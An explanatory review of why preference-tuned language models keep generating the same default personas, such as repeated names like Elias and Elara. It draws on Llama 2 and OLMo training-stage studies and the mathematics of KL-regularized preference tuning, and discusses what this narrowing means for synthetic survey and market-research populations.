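# Default personas of preference-tuned language models and the narrowing of synthetic populations

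## Default personas, post-training and synthetic populations

A default persona is the person a language model generates when a prompt asks for someone without specifying the details. In the blog post *AI Names*, Voss gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model Anthropic released in 2025, the same prompt 100 times, asking it to name a software developer in a novel and output only the name. Every response was "Marcus Chen".

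The request gave only an occupation. But it is hard to give a name without also suggesting a sex and an ancestry, so the model had to fill those in too, and it did so the same way every time. Some researchers ask for such details explicitly. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked for a short life story of someone in a given job, with the instruction to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Some details vary more. Voss's 100 plumbers had 46 different full names, though 47 of the 100 were named Frank.

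For a single novel this hardly matters. It matters more when a company or research group generates thousands of personas and treats them as customers, voters or survey respondents, because people who resemble none of the personas may be missing from the results. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether released chat models have narrow defaults, whether preference tuning (one stage of their training) produced those defaults, and whether simulated surveys and societies inherit them. Voss's counts show narrow defaults in one model but cannot show what produced them, because they come from a finished product with no earlier version for comparison.

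### The stages of training

A base model has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It continues whatever text it receives rather than following instructions, so a researcher who wants a character has to write an opening, such as "The carpenter is", for it to continue. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different people on different runs, so a model's default is a probability distribution over possible people. For software developers, Sonnet 4.5 assigns nearly all of the probability to one man.

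Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. Much of the evidence about causes comes from OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage. The SFT data for the Instruct version held a little over two million examples, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among their sources. A model can therefore pick up another model's habits during SFT, before preference tuning begins.

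Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons in which people or another model preferred one answer to a request over another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3 Instruct went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs. In the ordinary form of either method, judgements concern individual answers, not the set of answers that a thousand users would get, so a model can name every software developer Marcus Chen without being penalized for the repetition.

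Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often the last stage of post-training. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as math problems or code with tests, and training reinforces the behavior that led to a pass. These rewards don't directly concern fictional people, but the training changes the same weights that the model uses to generate them.

### What synthetic populations are for

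A synthetic population is a set of personas meant to represent a real population. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of synthetic populations by how demanding they are for the model. Exploratory uses include checking a questionnaire's wording before fieldwork. In substitutive use, the synthetic sample replaces a human one in a comparison between groups or conditions. In predictive use, it forecasts how people will respond to a product or policy. They object that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory work to support predictions, which require much more evidence.

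Market research is one large use of synthetic populations. Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, reports that PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive compared synthetic consumers with 9,300 human respondents across 57 surveys on personal-care products. The method reached roughly 90% of human survey reliability on hypothetical questions, rather than actual purchases. Political campaigns are another use. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, describe persona-based respondents as common practice in computational social science and in agent-based simulations, where simulated people act and react to one another.

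These projects differ in where their simulated people come from. In some, the model invents them. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make up respondents to a health survey in Colorado and Mississippi, fitted them to official population totals, and compared the result with a population built from real survey answers. Other projects start from official statistics. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew age, sex, race and state from US census data without a language model, then made three fuller versions of each persona. One added items such as income and occupation from census categories, another added party affiliation and leisure tastes, and for the third the model wrote a free description.

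All of Li and colleagues' versions keep the census's mix of ages and sexes. They differ in how many of each person's other details the model fills in, and defaults can come back in those details. A population can match the census on four attributes and still consist largely of people with the same job, hobbies and opinions.

### Narrowing and skew

Narrowing means that fewer kinds of people appear, or that a few kinds make up most of the population. Skew means that groups appear in proportions different from those of a stated reference population. For example, if 90% of workers in an occupation are women, a model that generates women and men equally often for that occupation is skewed. If further training raises the share of women to 90%, the model becomes narrower but is no longer skewed. If training instead lowered the share to 10%, the model would narrow by the same amount but become much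 more skewed.

Post-training has mixed effects in real models too. Gadhia and colleagues found that the life stories OLMo 3 wrote became more varied in content after post-training, but for most jobs the share of women among the characters moved further from US labour statistics.

The usual measure of narrowing starts from Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of type i. Entropy is awkward to read on its own, so researchers often convert it to exp(H), which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) interprets as the effective number of types: how many equally common types would give the same entropy. Four names with 25% each have H = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and they count as 4. If one of the four takes 97% and the others 1% each, H falls to 0.17 and the four names count as about 1.2.

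In Voss's lists, the software developers count as 1 type. The six different names for "the protagonist's wife" count as 2.1 types, because 80 of the 100 answers were Eleanor. The 46 plumbers count as about 29 types by full name but only about 6 by first name, so the figure means little without a definition of "type".

Pooling answers from several models can also overstate variety. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Benji Smith asked five Claude models for random male and female names 37,500 times in all, using several variants of the prompt. The answers contained 1,680 distinct names with an entropy of 7.1 bits, which gives an effective number of about 137 names (2 to the power 7.1). That figure overstates the variety of any one model, because the most common names differed from model to model. For Sonnet 4.5 alone, the effective number was about 22.

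Some researchers prefer a collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn characters share a name. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured an average of 7.3% across 20 models writing stories in four languages, before they tried any remedy. Fourteen equally common names would give about the same figure. This measure gives rare names less weight than exp(H) does, so the two measures can rank the same populations differently by narrowness.

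The measured skew of a synthetic population depends on the reference it is compared with. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million personas. A statistical model drawing on official data generated the personas' demographic attributes, and a language model wrote their descriptions. Song and Hong measured skew by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The same dataset was 1.81 percentage points from the resident register of April 2026 and 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The first figure means that the share of any group defined by sex, age band and province could differ from the register by at most 1.81 points.

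### Composition error and response error

A simulated survey can have two kinds of error. Composition error comes from who is in the synthetic population, and response error is a mistake in what a simulated person says or does, given their profile. Suppose half of a population is under 40, and 70% of that half back a policy, while 40% of the older half do. True support is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%.

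| Case | Weight of under-40s | Support, under 40 | Support, 40 and over | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Panel that is too young | 90% | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Same panel, reweighted | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Panel with no older people | 100% | 70% | none | 70% |
| Wrong answers, reweighted | 50% | 85% | 35% | 60% |

The panel that is too young gives 67% even though every simulated person on it answers correctly. Reweighting corrects the total to 55% by counting each older persona five times (50% divided by 10%) and each younger one about 0.56 times. With no older personas to weight up, the panel gives 70% whatever the weights. Song and Hong could match the Korean data to the register exactly in every cell only because none of the 204 combinations of sex, age band and province was empty.

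Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, and it does not correct narrowing within age groups. In a panel of 1,000 where 100 older personas are weighted to account for half the result, the standard formula for unequal weights gives an effective sample size of only about 360. If those 100 are near copies of one invented pensioner, reweighting gives the copies more influence.

Reweighting does not correct response error. If the model answers 85% and 35% for the two groups, the reweighted panel reports 60% instead of 55%. It is realistic for the model to overstate the gap between the groups, as it does here. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Aaron Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The total can also be correct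 when both groups are wrong. Answers of 85% and 25% would average to 55% with each group off by 15 points, which is why Kutzner and colleagues want accuracy reported for each subgroup.

Li and colleagues argue that earlier research on bias took the personas for granted and looked mainly at the answers. Composition error and response error need to be distinguished carefully when a model writes part of the profile. If the model adds a party affiliation to a persona, an error in that affiliation is a composition error, while an error in the vote the persona then casts is a response error.

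### What would show that post-training is the cause

A chat model's narrow default might come from the base model, since some names and stock characters are especially common in the training text. To show that post-training is responsible, one has to compare the same model before and after each stage, with comparable prompts, the same sampling settings and enough repeated draws to estimate how often each persona appears. A drop in variety between the SFT and DPO checkpoints would point to preference tuning, but a comparison of only the base model and the finished product would not show which stage caused the drop.

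Karouzos and colleagues made this kind of comparison for text in general, using 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints and 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Instruct version lost 38% of the base model's variety at SFT, another 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. The Think version, which learned from the written-out reasoning of just two other models, lost 62% at SFT and only 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. Both went through the same sequence of methods on different data, so the effect of DPO seems to depend heavily on how much variety remains after SFT. One complication is that SFT for Instruct started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so the step from base to Instruct covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

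It is hard to give base models and chat models comparable prompts, because chat models receive requests inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and base models normally do not. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) kept five tuned models fixed and changed only the format. On all three of its story-completion tasks, every model gave more varied answers to the bare instruction than to the templated one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a set of short everyday stories, the average distance between answers doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) runs the OLMo 2 base model on raw text and the later checkpoints through their chat template, so its comparison changes the format along with the training. Gadhia and colleagues also had to word the base model's prompt differently, as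 the opening of a story.

A reasonable check is to give the tuned checkpoints the base model's raw opening as well as the chat request. If the narrowing appears with both prompts, the format cannot be the whole explanation. If it appears only with the chat request, post-training may still be the cause, because models learn to respond to the template's markers during that training, but the base and chat models were given different prompts, so their outputs are not directly comparable. Karouzos and colleagues tested one change of format by suppressing the Think models' written-out reasoning, which restored almost none of the lost variety. The reasoning step is therefore an unlikely cause, but the effect of the chat template remains untested.

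The comparison also has to count the personas' names, ages, jobs and places at every checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect a loss of spread without showing which perspectives have gone. Those measures could also miss a default persona, because a model could write a hundred quite different stories and name the main character Marcus in all of them.

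## Customers invented by Llama 2 before and after preference tuning

An early comparison of the names, ages and places that models invent before and after post-training came from marketing research. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with the chat model Meta made from it. Each model invented 100 customers for a product at temperature 1, the setting that samples tokens at exactly the model's probabilities. Each customer had a first and last name, gender, age, nationality, ethnicity and Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 categories in a popular personality test). The models also wrote each customer's review of the product, an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch and keeps the coffee warm.

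Mohammadi generated the customers one at a time. When a model writes a list of 100 people, every entry depends on the entries before it. Separate requests make the draws independent, but they also expose any default the model has.

| Attribute | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wide range, led by American, British and German | American, Chinese and a few Mexican |
| Ethnicity | White, Asian, Black, Latino and smaller groups such as Ashkenazi Jewish | Mostly White and Asian, some Latino |
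| Age | Under 10 to almost 70, centered near 30 | 28 to 35, most often 32 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Almost all female |
| Myers-Briggs type | All 16 | 6 |
| Average review length | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Review sentiment, from −1 to +1 | −0.75 to +0.97 | Almost all near +1 |

The chat model's customers were often called Emily or Samantha, with Jones and Wang as common surnames. The base model's names varied much more.

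The base model's customers were varied, but they would make a poor sample of coffee-machine buyers. Some were under ten years old, and about four in five were male. Mohammadi does not compare the customers with any real population. If half the real buyers were women, the base model would overrepresent men by about 30 percentage points, and the chat model would overrepresent women by almost 50. The chat model's customers were also less varied in gender, with an effective number of genders close to 1, compared with about 1.65 for the base model's 80/20 split.

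The base model's male majority may come from its training text. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, among the English training documents containing pronouns, 51% contained "he" or a related form and 28% contained "she". Meta warned that the model might generate "he" more often as a result. The chat model's female majority is harder to explain.

The reviews also became less varied. Some of the base model's reviewers complained that the machine was too big for the table or that their coffee was cold when they got back to the office. The chat model's reviewers nearly all loved it. They called it a "game changer", and many introduced themselves as busy professionals. A company testing a product idea on these customers would have learned very little about what might be wrong with it.

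A sample of 100 is large enough to show differences this big, but not to show that the model never produces a particular group. A group that makes up 3% of the model's output would be missing from about one in 20 samples of this size, and a group that makes up 1% would be missing from more than one in three. The chat model may well produce an occasional 50-year-old. Mohammadi also cautions that the shares of particular groups depend heavily on the prompt, and that demographic bias was not the subject of the paper. The paper does not print the persona prompts, which makes the result difficult to repeat.

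### Which stage narrowed the customers

Mohammadi attributes the loss of variety to RLHF. The experiment can't establish that RLHF was the cause, because Meta used several training steps to turn the base model into the chat model.

According to *Llama 2*, Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, for which it collected 27,540 high-quality examples. For RLHF, it then trained two scoring models, or reward models, on human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Mohammadi suggests that the small number of ratings, put at 4,000, made collapse more likely. Meta actually collected about 1.4 million comparisons. (The 4,000 may come from Meta's final human evaluation, which used about that many prompts.)

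Meta first used the reward models for rejection sampling, which meant generating several answers to a prompt, picking the one with the highest reward, and training the language model to reproduce it. It then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model directly to raise its reward. Meta did rejection sampling only with the 70B version and trained the smaller models, including the 7B, on that version's selected answers. The 7B model's Emily, aged 32, could therefore have come from the human-written examples, the 70B model's answers, or PPO.

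Preference tuning may not have caused most of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues found that in OLMo 3 it removed less variety than supervised fine-tuning did.

The two models also received prompts in different formats in the customer experiment, because Mohammadi put the chat model's request in its chat template. Two other tests in the paper avoid this problem because both models continued the same raw text.

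In one of these tests, Mohammadi had each model generate 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", a prompt about the computer programming pioneer. The average similarity in wording between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. The chat model's continuations fell into four groups, each with its own standard account of Hopper's life. Mohammadi then edited one of them so that its next sentence began "She was not". After a few unlikely words, the chat model returned to one of its usual accounts.

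The other test used the opening "Steve is the CEO of a startup company". For each of the next 64 tokens, Mohammadi took the five most likely candidates and calculated their entropy. Over 100 continuations, the mean was 1.48 bits for the base model, equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens, and 0.96 bits for the chat model, equivalent to about 1.9. Five equally likely tokens would give the maximum of 2.32 bits. The measure ignores candidates below the top five, so it probably understates the base model's variety where many words would fit, such as at a name.

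The chat template therefore can't fully explain the narrowing in Llama 2. However, these tests measure variety in wording more than variety in invented people, because one prompt was about Hopper, a real person, and the other had already supplied a name, a sex and a job.

### How a reward concentrates the output

Mohammadi illustrates the possible mechanism with a model choosing between two names for a chatbot, "Jeepiti" and "Chats and Giggles", which a reward model scores 1.0 and 0.4. Each update subtracts the model's current expected reward from the reward of the name just tried, and adds the difference to that name's log-odds. After four updates, the probability of "Jeepiti" has risen from 50% to about 90%. Further updates can raise it more, making "Chats and Giggles" even less likely, though it may be a perfectly good name.

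Most RLHF adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, called the reference model. Training then tries to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π is the distribution of the model in training and π_ref is that of the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A larger β makes it more costly to move away.

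As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, the penalty has two parts. Its negative equals the entropy of π plus the average of ln π_ref(y). The objective therefore favors answers with high rewards, a wide spread of answers, and answers that were already likely under the reference model. Setting its derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summed to one, gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. The best distribution is therefore

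π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Preference tuning multiplies the odds between any two answers by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. If the reference model generates two names equally often and one has a reward 0.2 higher, β = 0.05 shifts the odds to e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favor of that name. It then makes up about 98% of the two names' combined output, compared with 73% at β = 0.2.

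A reward gap of 0.2 is small. The gap between two answers usually represents the log-odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the higher-scoring name 55% of the time. In this example, training turns a 55/45 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the output.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general rule that training multiplies an answer's reference probability by p to the power 1/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model generated two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer one of them, that answer ends up with 99.9999% of the probability when β is 0.1. A slight majority can have the same effect, even when raters are nearly indifferent between two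 synonyms.

Meta used β = 0.01 for the 7B chat model. It also rescaled the rewards, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.2 above. If one name scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher than another, the formula would give odds of nearly 500 million to one. But the formula describes the result of training that reaches its optimum. Meta ran PPO for only 200 to 400 rounds and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the real model was probably far from that optimum.

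Slocum and colleagues trained a 7B Mistral model with DPO on a public preference dataset, then used it to generate 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories often reused the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. The doctor is called Amelia in both examples they print. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that were not words.

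They then changed the training objective to give entropy its own weight, separate from closeness to the reference model. With entropy weighted twice as heavily as closeness, the doctors became more varied and text quality dropped much less. The experiment shows that the objective used in preference tuning can change how often a name recurs. It can't show how much variety the base model had, because it starts from a model that had already been through post-training.

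Not all of this concentration is harmful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. Giving extra weight to the majority helps filter out such errors, as a majority vote does. This makes sense when one answer is better, but much less sense when choosing a name for a doctor.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

These calculations assume that one name earns more reward than another, but it is not obvious why it would. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. They draw on older psychological research, which found that people like things they have met before and tend to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. (The paper takes its title from a prompting method for recovering variety.)

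The paper models the reward as the real quality of an answer plus α · ln π_ref(y). The second term is higher for text that the base model considers likely, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

where r_true is the real quality. If several answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out. Training then raises each of their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to sum to one.

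If α is twice β, the power is 3. For four equally good names with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the cubed probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives new probabilities of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The effective number of names falls from 3.6 to 2.4. All four names are still possible, but in a set of 100 personas the rarest would appear about once instead of ten times.

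To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer with the higher likelihood under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When an answer's likelihood advantage over the other rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

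A broader test had similar results. Across four datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-4 had made the judgements in one of the datasets, so the tendency is not limited to human raters.

The 0.57 estimate can't go straight into the formula because it uses the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, each token counts for only 1/200 of the average, so α on the formula's scale would be about 0.003. With β = 0.05, that gives a power of only about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would give more than 12. For a reply that consists of a single name, the two scales nearly coincide, so the effect could be large if raters feel about names as they do about whole answers, which the HelpSteer data can't show.

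The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues' test is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so purely because it is typical.

Typicality bias also fails to explain why the customers changed from mostly male to almost all female, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. If the base model's 80/20 split were the starting point, cubing it would give 98.5% men. Reaching 99% women would require a reward for female customers. At Meta's β of 0.01, that reward could be tiny, about 0.06 of a standard deviation, which a reward model could easily pick up by accident. The change could equally have come from supervised fine-tuning, the 70B model's answers or the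 different prompts, and Mohammadi's data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### When variety survives training

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that with a small β, the objective's optimal solution is itself collapsed. The two conclusions are mathematically compatible, since a probability of one in 500 million is still above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion is more useful for synthetic populations, because a person with that probability will almost never appear in one.

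The formula does preserve the relative proportions of answers with exactly equal rewards, because the exponential factor is the same for all of them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, when several options share the highest reward. Four equally rewarded names at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would stay at those shares, so any skew in the reference model would remain. To correct this, GX-Chen and colleagues add reward to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until all the good answers are equally likely.

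When rewards differ, a stronger penalty preserves more variety but usually lowers the reward. *SuperHF* (2023) compared two training runs of LLaMA, Meta's earlier model, that differed only in the penalty. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. With β = 0.35, its answers were about as varied as the base model's, and the reward was slightly lower. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that strengthening the penalty increased variety more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which analyzed models trained to find routes through a network, found that the penalty helps only if the base model is already reasonably good at the task and otherwise holds back learning.

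Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, ran an experiment on invented people that comes close to the case of equal rewards. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a standard data format. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, so the reward did not favor any name, city or job. They trained the model further in several ways and generated 10,000 answers with each version. They measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. The counts of first names below are calculated from their percentages.

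| Further training | Valid answers | Average variety | Different first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,390 |
| SFT | 99.6% | 17.4% | about 2,210 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,280 |
| Online SFT | 99.5% | 17.1% | about 2,480 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | about 1,160 |
| Online diverse preference optimization | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,190 |

The original model's 24.1% is inflated because fewer than half of its answers were valid, and a smaller set of answers will contain a larger share of new ones. The figure is therefore not evidence that SFT or ordinary DPO narrowed the personas. Online DPO clearly did narrow them, since the model trained with it produced fewer different first names across almost 10,000 valid people than the original model did across about 4,550.

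Ordinary DPO takes its preferred and rejected answers from the initial model, while online DPO takes them from the model as it changes during training. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when the online model's answers become less varied, so does its training data. A common name will also appear more often among the preferred answers simply because it is common, and each appearance can make the model slightly more likely to produce it. This feedback, which the formula for the best distribution leaves out, may be why the equal rewards did not preserve the rarer names.

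Diverse preference optimization, proposed by Lanchantin and colleagues, uses the same training rule as DPO but chooses the pairs differently. In the version in the table, the preferred answers are valid personas with rare names, cities or jobs, and the rejected answers are valid personas with common ones. The resulting personas were more than six times as varied as those from online DPO, and almost as many answers were valid. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a set of personas, and a lot depends on which answers the training data compares.

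A KL penalty isn't always necessary to preserve variety either. Karouzos and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 models trained from the base model with only reinforcement learning, skipping SFT and DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. The reinforcement learning stage of the Think version had no KL penalty, and variety rose slightly during it. On creative writing, the models trained only by reinforcement learning kept almost all of the base model's variety, probably because their rewards had little to do with stories. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the Think and Instruct versions, which had lost 63% of the variety.

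## Names, jobs and places in 20,000 stories by four chat models

In Mohammadi's study, every invented person had to be a customer for a coffee machine. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) instead asked four chat models for a story, without suggesting a subject or a character, and counted the names, jobs and settings in the results.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of OLMo. These small models were chosen so that the budget would cover more stories, but larger models from the same families behaved similarly. Each model received five prompts, 1,000 times each. The prompts only asked the model to write or tell a story, with small differences in wording such as an added "please" or "me". The 20,000 stories came to 12.8 million words.

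A fifth model, GPT-5.4 Nano, listed the first names, settings and professions in each story. Hamilton and Mimno checked that the listed words appeared in the story and split phrases into single words. For each story they kept one name, one setting and one profession, choosing the word most common across the collection. They dropped words that only one of the four models used, which left 71 names, 247 locations and 345 professions. They then used changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding abrupt shifts in a series of numbers, to identify a core of 11 very frequent words.

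At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. The three names are Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). The other six are jobs (clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), each of which appears in 1.9% to 6.6% of the stories.

The 88.3% figure counts lighthouses as well as names, so it overstates how often the same people appear. The three names cover about 56% of stories. The counting rule also favors common names, because a story about Thomas with a minor character called Elias counts as an Elias story. Even so, Elias appears in only 50 of 272,600 stories that people posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Those writers were answering many different prompts, which should add some variety, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 0.02% and 26.5%.

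### Each model has its own favorite name

The four models share a setting much more than they share a main character, and pooling their stories hides how narrow each model is. Elias makes up about one in every 93 words of Gemini's stories. Mara is just as frequent in GPT's stories, appearing in more than 60% of them, and is nearly absent from the other models' stories. Elara appears mainly in OLMo's. Claude almost never used Elias and rarely used Mara or Elara, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

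Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar pattern when they prompted models for a story built around five pictograms. In about 200 stories, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named 75 characters Elias. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller relative of the GPT model above, used Mira more often than Mara and repeated both much less. Across 19 models, Elara accounted for 18% of the named characters in English stories, compared with 0.7% for Jacob, the most common name in the US birth records they used. None of the five most frequent names in the English stories was among the 100 most popular in those records, but the records end in 2008, so a name that became fashionable later could be missing. Elias is also an ordinary name in some places, such as Berlin, where it was among the 100 most popular in the 2023 birth register.

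### The search for a source

The simplest explanation would be that these words are common in the text the models learned from. To test this, Hamilton and Mimno first looked at about 2,700 novels published from 2007 to 2021. They then looked at the pretraining data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public training data. This data, the text the base model learned from, held about 3.9 billion documents. To find the stories in it, they trained a small classifier on examples labeled by another model. In a test, the classifier caught 98% of fiction, but about a quarter of what it labeled fiction was something else.

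The fairest comparison is between OLMo's stories and its training data, since the other companies keep their training data secret. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
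| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The name "Elara" is almost unknown in novels and rare in the pretraining data. It is much more common in the post-training stories, but OLMo uses it about 60 times as often as they do. OLMo also uses "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often as those stories, but it uses "conductor" less often, so post-training doesn't amplify every word on the list.

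Core words are also rare when counted by story. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) include at least one. A model that wrote stories in the same proportions as its data would only occasionally write about a lighthouse or Elias.

The core words appear in a larger share of stories at each later training stage: 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But most of the stories containing them are in the supervised fine-tuning data, which has 2,092, compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the fine-tuning stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and its derivatives.

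The rising percentages don't show that preference tuning rewarded these words, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer where the data held pairs. If the rejected stories mention Elara just as often, training on the pairs with DPO would not directly favour the name. Counting the core words in the rejected answers would be an easy and useful check.

### Why a rare name is hard to explain

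Typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text, doesn't easily explain a name as unusual as Elara, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes rare names rarer. Mara is about seven times as frequent as Elara in the pretraining fiction. If the base model's choices followed those frequencies, a power of 3 would make Mara about 380 times as frequent as Elara, but in OLMo's stories Elara is 78 times as frequent as Mara.

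The idea fits better if the sharpening begins after supervised fine-tuning has changed the model. In the post-training stories, Elara is the most frequent of the three names, followed by Elias and then Mara, the same order as in OLMo's output. Raising the post-training rates to a power of 2.7 would make Elara about 7 times as frequent as Elias, and Elias about 11 times as frequent as Mara. The actual ratios in OLMo's stories are 7.4 and 10.5.

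The match is surprisingly close, but three names are far too few to establish anything. The comparison also leaves out ordinary names. If Sarah or John is more common than Elara in the same post-training stories, sharpening should have favored them instead. Hamilton and Mimno give rates only for the core words, so their figures don't show whether this is the case.

Another problem with overall frequency is that it includes stories whose names were mostly settled by the request, such as fan fiction about a particular cartoon. These stories are little evidence of what a model does with "Write a story". Elara's frequency in answers to open requests is more relevant, and it could be much higher than her average across all stories. A topic analysis offers some support for this, since the lighthouse stories were most concentrated in generic fiction, although they didn't dominate any of the ten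 topics.

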